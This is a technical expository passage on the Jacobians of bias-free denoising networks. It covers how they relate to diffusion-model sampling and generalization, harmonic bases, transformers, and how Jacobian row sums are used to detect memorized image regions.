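The formula $f(y) = A_y y$ holds for any bias-free ReLU network, but the picture of a projection needs more. It requires $U_i$ and $V_i$ to match, which makes the Jacobian close to symmetric: noisy pixel $j$ has the same weight in the estimate of pixel $i$ as noisy pixel $i$ has in the estimate of pixel $j$. Milanfar and Delbracio list symmetry among the properties of an ideal denoiser. For Gaussian noise of a known level, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues show in their 2023 paper, the ideal Jacobian is

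$$A_y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\text{Cov}[x \mid y],$$

where the covariance describes how pixels vary together among the clean images that could have produced $y$. Covariance is the same in both directions, so the matrix is symmetric.

BF-ConvUNext, the small color denoiser from 2026, seems to lack the near-symmetry of the 2020 networks. Markou reports a value of 0.93 for the ratio $\|J - J^{\mathsf T}\| / \|J\|$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The ratio is zero for a symmetric matrix. The paper doesn't specify the norm, the images or the noise level. If the norm is the usual square root of the sum of squared entries, the ratio would be about 1.41 for a large matrix of independent random numbers, and a value of 0.93 would mean that the antisymmetric part, $(J - J^{\mathsf T})/2$, accounts for 22% of the Jacobian's squared norm.

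Mohan and colleagues compared $U_i$ with $V_i$ only inside the signal subspace, whereas Markou's ratio also includes the many directions that the network nearly removes. Suppose a Jacobian has 50 singular values of 1 with perfectly matched patterns and 1,550 singular values of 0.1 with unrelated patterns. It would easily pass the 2020 test but still score about 0.69 on Markou's ratio.

This can't be the whole explanation, because DnCNN also scores low when the measurement covers the entire matrix. Reehorst and Schniter measured it on 17 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Terris, Moreau and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant plug-and-play image reconstruction*, used ten patches of 64 by 64 pixels and included several newer networks. Both teams report the square of the ratio, so the table gives the square roots of their values to match Markou's figure, again assuming the usual norm.

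| Denoiser | Measured by | Ratio | Antisymmetric share of squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | Reehorst and Schniter | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| DnCNN | Terris and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| DRUNet (convolutional) | Terris and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.8% |
| SwinIR (transformer) | Terris and colleagues | 0.78 | 15% |
| BF-ConvUNext (bias-free) | Markou | 0.93 | 22% |
| SCUNet (part transformer) | Terris and colleagues | 0.98 | 24% |
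| BM3D (no neural network) | Reehorst and Schniter | 1.10 | 31% |

The DnCNN in these tests is the ordinary version, so a network with constants can have a nearly symmetric Jacobian, while one without them can have a very asymmetric Jacobian. For two bias-free layers, $A_y = W_2 D_y W_1$, which is symmetric for every image if $W_2$ is the transpose of $W_1$, but ordinary training doesn't impose that. Near-symmetry seems to be a feature of DnCNN and some similar networks, so the 2020 finding shouldn't be extended to bias-free networks in general.

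BF-ConvUNext differs from DnCNN in its layers and in its use of several image scales and color. Markou also trained it on clipped pixels, and the covariance formula assumes unclipped noise, so even a perfect denoiser for that task need not be symmetric. One trained network isn't enough to show which difference matters most.

Training encourages a symmetric Jacobian only indirectly, because the squared error depends on a network's outputs and not on their derivatives. Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* about a diffusion model's denoiser trained on ImageNet photographs. Its Jacobian was significantly asymmetric, and the symmetric part had negative eigenvalues, which a covariance matrix cannot have.

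*Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a much smaller antisymmetric share, at most 0.66%, for a network trained on small color images. This share is for the Jacobian of the score, where the score is the gradient of the log probability of noisy images. For a denoiser, that Jacobian equals $(A_y - I)/\sigma^2$. Subtracting the identity leaves the antisymmetric part unchanged but greatly changes the total squared size it is divided by. If $d = 50$ in an image of 1,600 pixels, $A_y$ has a squared size of 50, while $A_y - I$ has one of about 1,550. An antisymmetric part with a squared size of 11 is then 22% of the first and 0.7% of the second. The low figure for the score is therefore compatible with a denoiser as asymmetric as Markou's.

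Asymmetry has a further consequence for the residual $r(y) = y - f(y)$. Suppose the residual were the gradient of some function $\phi$, so that $r_i = \partial\phi/\partial y_i$. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so

$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial y_j} = \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial y_j\,\partial y_i} = \frac{\partial r_j}{\partial y_i}.$$

If the residual is the gradient of a scalar function $\phi$, its Jacobian, $I - A_y$, must be symmetric, and so must $A_y$. A gradient always integrates to zero around a closed loop, but a residual with an asymmetric Jacobian can have a nonzero integral. An ideal denoiser's residual is $-\sigma^2$ times the score, which is the gradient of the log density. A denoiser with an asymmetric $A_y$ can approximate that score, but its residual is not exactly a multiple of the score of any probability distribution.

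Asymmetry in the Jacobian matters for image-reconstruction methods that treat the residual as the gradient of a penalty to be minimized. Reehorst and Schniter proved that no such penalty exists when the Jacobian is asymmetric, and they considered even DnCNN "far from symmetric" for this purpose. Asymmetry matters less for denoising itself, since BM3D was among the best methods of the 2000s, and SwinIR and SCUNet are more accurate than DnCNN.

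A designer can make the symmetry exact by having the network compute a single number, $\log p(y)$, and obtaining the denoiser from its gradient. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) does this and also removes all constants from the convolutional layers, so the input and output patterns match exactly. Requiring the network to be a gradient may do little harm. According to the survey of earlier work in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (2026), Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho found that this constraint reduced a diffusion network's image quality little or not at all.

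## From denoisers to the study of how diffusion models generalize

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. It does this with a denoiser, so a method for analysing denoisers also applies to these image generators. Simoncelli's group began building generators from bias-free networks in 2020, and later used the Jacobian to study why such generators produce new images instead of copying their training data.

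### The score inside a denoiser

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of clean images and $g$ the Gaussian density of the noise. The density of noisy images is

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, g(y - x)\, dx.$$

The gradient of a Gaussian is the Gaussian times a linear term, $\nabla_y\, g(y-x) = \frac{x-y}{\sigma^2}\, g(y-x)$. Differentiating under the integral and dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ therefore gives

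$$\sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \int (x - y)\, \frac{p(x)\, g(y-x)}{p_\sigma(y)}\, dx = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y.$$

The fraction is the probability of $x$ given $y$, so the integral is the average clean image given $y$, minus $y$ itself. This difference is the correction an ideal denoiser makes. The left side is $\sigma^2$ times the score. Miyasawa published this identity in 1961, though most researchers call it Tweedie's formula.

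We can check this with the Wiener filter. For one frequency with signal power $P$, the noisy coefficient $y$ is Gaussian with variance $P + \sigma^2$, so the score is $-y/(P+\sigma^2)$. Adding $\sigma^2$ times the score to $y$ gives $\frac{P}{P+\sigma^2}\,y$, which is the Wiener filter's output.

A denoiser moves an image toward higher probability under the density of noisy images at one noise level. A generator therefore needs the score at many noise levels to get from pure noise to a clean image.

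### Generating images with a bias-free network

Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2020), in *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser*, turned the identity into a sampler, a procedure for generating images. It starts from noise and repeats three steps:

1. Run the denoiser and compute its correction, $f(y) - y$.
2. Estimate the remaining noise from the size of the correction, $\hat\sigma^2 = \|f(y)-y\|^2/N$.
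3. Apply a fraction $h$ of the correction and add a little fresh noise.

In symbols, with $z$ a new draw of noise of standard deviation 1,

$$y_{\text{new}} = y + h\,(f(y) - y) + \gamma z, \qquad \gamma^2 = \left[(1-\beta h)^2 - (1-h)^2\right]\hat\sigma^2.$$

The formula for $\gamma$ makes the noise fall at a chosen rate. Suppose $\hat\sigma = 100$, $h = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. An accurate correction leaves noise of 90. The target is $(1-\beta h)\,\hat\sigma = 95$, so the sampler adds fresh noise of $\sqrt{95^2 - 90^2} \approx 30$. With $\beta = 1$, it adds none. The fresh noise helps the sampler avoid getting stuck at a local peak of probability.

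Earlier samplers lowered the noise in preset steps, with a denoiser matched to each one. In Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli's sampler, the noise level depends on the denoiser's last output, so they used the bias-free DnCNN, which can work at whatever level comes up. An ordinary network outside its training range would also spoil the second step, because its residual is too small there and the sampler would treat the image as nearly clean.

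The network, trained on 40-by-40-pixel patches from the Berkeley photographs, generated patches with sharp contours, junctions and shading. When no fresh noise was added during sampling, it typically needed fewer than 40 steps. The signal subspace grows as the noise falls, so broad structure appears first and detail later. The same sampler can also fill in missing pixels or sharpen a blurred picture if each step is made to agree with the known measurements.

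Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli described the method as an ascent toward probable images. In 2026, Kadkhodaie and colleagues proved that a version of it samples from approximately the right distribution if the denoiser is accurate and the images have low intrinsic dimension.

### From copies to new images

When such a model is trained on a finite set of images, the denoiser with the lowest possible training error gives every other image zero probability, so its output is always a weighted average of the training images. As Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) explain in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, a generator built on this denoiser can only reproduce its training set. A network that generates new images must therefore differ from this denoiser in a useful way, even though it was trained to minimize the same error.

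In a 2023 paper that started this line of work in Simoncelli's group, Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied when this happens. They trained bias-free UNets on sets of 1 to 100,000 face photographs, each 80 by 80 pixels. For each set size, they trained two networks on sets with no images in common, after removing near-duplicates from the data. They then ran the 2020 sampler on both networks from the same initial noise.

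When trained on 100 faces or fewer, each network produced near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training face but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any in either training set, and the error on training images matched the error on unseen ones at every noise level.

From some starting points, however, the two networks diverged about halfway through and ended at different faces. The general result also held for bedrooms and for a bias-free DnCNN with about a tenth as many parameters, on smaller images.

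The number of images required depends on the size of the network and of the pictures. A thousand of these faces contain 6.4 million pixel values, slightly fewer than the UNet's 7.6 million parameters, while 100,000 contain 84 times as many values as the network has parameters. This comparison is crude, since neighbouring pixels are far from independent, but it helps explain why copying gets harder as the number of images grows.

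This is generalization beyond the training images, which is separate from the generalization across noise levels in the 2020 paper. A bias-free network that has memorized one face could still recover it at noise levels outside its training range. The ordinary DnCNN denoised new photographs well, but only at noise levels within its training range.

All the networks in the 2023 study were bias-free, but the separate-sets comparison doesn't depend on removing the constants. Niedoba and colleagues cite evidence that independently trained diffusion models produce nearly identical images across many architectures and training procedures.

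Agreement between two networks also doesn't make them right. They share an architecture and a training method, so they could agree on the same wrong distribution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues derived a bound that shows what being right would take. The error in the generator's distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most

$$\int_0^\infty \big[\text{MSE}(f,\sigma) - \text{MSE}(f^\star,\sigma)\big]\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma,$$

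where $f^\star$ is the ideal denoiser. The network would have to denoise almost optimally at every noise level. For photographs nobody knows the optimum, so the authors turned to the Jacobian, and then to artificial images.

### Harmonic patterns

The 2020 analysis supplied the starting point, $f(y) = A_y\,y$. If the Jacobian is symmetric, its two sets of singular patterns merge into one set of eigenvectors $e_k$, and

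$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (e_k^{\mathsf T} y)\, e_k.$$

Here the shrinkage factors $\lambda_k$ take the place of the singular values. The equality is exact only if the network is bias-free and the symmetry is exact, and the symmetry held only approximately. In a network with additive constants, a small $\lambda_k$ still means that the output barely responds to changes along $e_k$, but the sum no longer reproduces the output.

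In the idealized denoiser with fixed patterns, a pattern with shrinkage factor $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda\sigma^2$ to the total error. Of this, $\lambda^2\sigma^2$ is noise that gets through, and $\lambda(1-\lambda)\sigma^2$ comes from shrinking the picture along with the noise. The 2020 effective dimensionality, $\sum\lambda_k^2$, counts only the noise that gets through, which is half the error for a pattern with $\lambda = 1/2$.

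The description of the patterns was new in 2023. In the network trained on 100,000 faces, they oscillated along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas, with finer ripples for smaller $\lambda_k$. Kadkhodaie and colleagues called a set of such patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. They proposed that the architecture and training push networks toward such bases, and that the networks generalize from relatively few photographs because these bases suit photographs.

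The first test used artificial images made of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, where a number $\alpha$ sets the degree of smoothness. Mathematicians already knew the best possible error rate for this class, and that harmonic patterns called bandlets achieve it. The squared coefficients in the best basis fall off as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, which gives

$$\text{MSE} \sim \sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

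On a plot of output PSNR against input PSNR, this is a line of slope $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. At $\alpha = 4$ the best slope is 0.8, so halving the noise raises the output PSNR by 4.8 decibels. UNets trained on 100,000 such images came close to the predicted slope at each smoothness tested, and their Jacobians had harmonic patterns resembling bandlets.

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the case worked out earlier, where squared coefficients fall as $1/k^2$. The slope is then 1/2, the value Mohan and colleagues measured on photographs in 2020. The theory applies in the limit of low noise and ignores constant factors, so a network can match the slope and still have, for example, twice the best possible error.

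If networks favour harmonic patterns, they should use them even where they make denoising worse. The second test therefore used pictures of a single disk that varied in only five ways, which were the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five directions and discard the rest, with an error of $5\sigma^2$ and a slope of 1. The trained network kept those five directions, but it also partly kept extra patterns that rippled around the edge of the disk and across the background, and it kept more of them as the noise fell. The noise that remained in these patterns brought the slope below 1.

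In the third test, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. The network denoised these images much worse than ordinary faces, although the shuffle makes the task no harder in principle, because a denoiser could undo it, clean the face and shuffle it again. Convolutions combine neighbouring pixels, and the shuffle puts unrelated pixels next to each other.

When the researchers unshuffled the network's patterns, they still found ripples that followed the face, though noisier ones. The architecture had no access to the original neighbourhoods, so at least some of that structure must have come from the data, which complicates the explanation.

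The study won one of five Outstanding Paper Awards at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*, the awards committee (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) called it "a critical missing piece of our understanding of visual generative models." The authors noted that they had no formal definition of a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis, but suspected that the harmonics come from the convolutions and the adaptation from the ReLUs.

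### Transformers without harmonics

Many newer image generators use transformers, which mix information across the image through attention instead of convolution. In *On inductive biases that enable generalization of diffusion transformers*, An, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a diffusion transformer with a standard color UNet that needed as much computation. The UNet, which they do not describe as bias-free, had harmonic patterns when trained on 100,000 images. This suggests that the patterns don't depend on deleting the constants.

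The transformer had no harmonic bases, and its eigenvectors looked like random sparse dots whether it had trained on 10 images or 100,000. Yet it generalized at least as well as the UNet. With 1,000 or 10,000 training images, the gap between its accuracy on training and unseen images was smaller than the UNet's. Harmonic bases therefore can't be necessary for generalizing beyond the training set, even if they describe convolutional networks well.

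An and colleagues found instead that each position's attention concentrated on nearby positions as the training set grew. To test whether this mattered, they restricted attention to small windows in the first six of the transformer's twelve layers, which narrowed the gap on all six datasets. The restriction improved image quality when they trained on 10,000 images, but left it about the same or slightly worse with 100,000.

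The missing harmonics could be partly due to the method. Eigenvectors form a set of perpendicular patterns only if the matrix is symmetric, and the Jacobian of the transformer SwinIR is far from symmetric. If diffusion transformers are similar, the eigenvectors of their Jacobians may describe poorly what they do.

Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026) found the same contrast by a different method in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*. They generated a million untrained networks with random weights, measured how the output pixels varied together, and took the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Convolutional UNets produced harmonic patterns, which followed the shapes in a picture when the input was a noisy version of that picture. Transformers again produced no such patterns. A good part of a UNet's harmonic structure is therefore present before training.

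Other results from Floros and colleagues fit the 2023 account less well. When they trained UNets on data that varied along a single pattern, the networks learned fine ripples better than broad ones. A harmonic pattern that is prominent in the untrained network isn't necessarily easy for it to learn.

Niedoba and colleagues work on a rival approach that predicts a network's output without using its Jacobian. For each part of the noisy image, these models compare the surrounding pixels with the same region in the training images, and average the images that match best there. Because different training images can match best in different places, the combined image can be new. One version uses the Wiener filter to decide which surrounding pixels to compare. Locality is central to these models, as it is to An and colleagues' work, but the models are approximations, with their largest errors at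 intermediate noise levels.

### Jacobians of large image generators

A full Jacobian is too big to compute for a modern generator. However, a researcher can find how it acts on a pattern $v$ by running the network twice:

$$A_y v \approx \frac{f(y + \delta v) - f(y)}{\delta}.$$

Repeating this with each result as the next $v$ gradually picks out the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (September 2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, used this method to compare three transformers trained on ImageNet. The models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, while their denoising errors were too close to rank them. For an ideal denoiser, a large eigenvalue means that the plausible clean images vary a lot along that pattern. The smallest model gave similar outputs for all nearby inputs, as though fewer clean images were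 plausible.

With only three models, a random ranking would match the order of image quality one time in six. Graikos and colleagues got better evidence by changing the eigenvalues during training. They added a second denoising task in which they nudged the noisy input along the network's own error, which encourages a stronger response in that direction. This improved the generated images. Damping the response to random nudges also helped, and using both methods helped more. A good generator apparently needs to be sensitive to a few meaningful changes and insensitive to the rest.

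Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (November 2026), in *JaRS*, used the rows of the Jacobian to find which parts of a generated image a model had copied from its training data. In the 2020 networks, the weights in each row summed to about one. Mahajan and colleagues found the same for new content in large diffusion models at intermediate noise levels, but found that the sums drop sharply in memorized regions, where the model outputs stored values and makes little use of its input.

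The sum of a row's weights can distinguish a memorized region from a blank wall, which a single weight cannot do. When a denoiser averages 400 pixels of blank wall, each pixel's weight on itself is only 1/400, almost as small as in a memorized region. But the row still sums to one, compared with roughly zero for the memorized region. Computing the sums also takes little computation, because the researcher only has to brighten the whole input slightly and measure how much each output pixel changes. This method located copied regions better than earlier ones in seven of ten settings, including versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

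It might fail on a bias-free network, which cannot output a stored constant. Since $f(y) = A_y\,y$, a row of zeros always gives a black pixel. In one of the 2023 experiments, a bias-free network trained on a single face at varying brightness had a leading pattern nearly identical to that face. If such a network projected exactly onto a face with a mean pixel value of 120 and a standard deviation of 50, its row sums would average 0.85. Memorization would barely lower the average, though the sums would vary from pixel to pixel with the brightness of the stored face.

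### Looking at the layers

The Jacobian describes a network's overall action but not its separate layers. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) examined the internal activations. They trained a blind UNet on 1.2 million ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels. This network used layer normalization, so it lacked the scale equivariance of the 2020 networks, but the analysis didn't need that property.

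They averaged the activation of each of the 512 channels in the UNet's middle block over all positions. The resulting 512 averages were sparse, with roughly 20 to 30% of the channels active for a typical image. Some channels responded to most images, while others were specialized for content such as dog faces, birds on branches or regular grids. Wavelet thresholding relies on the same kind of sparsity.

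To find out what the 512 numbers captured, the researchers ran a version of the 2020 sampler and adjusted the image at each step until its numbers matched those of a target photograph. The generated images shared the target's overall layout and many of its textures, but their small details were in different places. When they grouped ImageNet pictures by these numbers alone, the groups only partly matched the object labels. Dogs, for instance, were grouped by pose, not breed.
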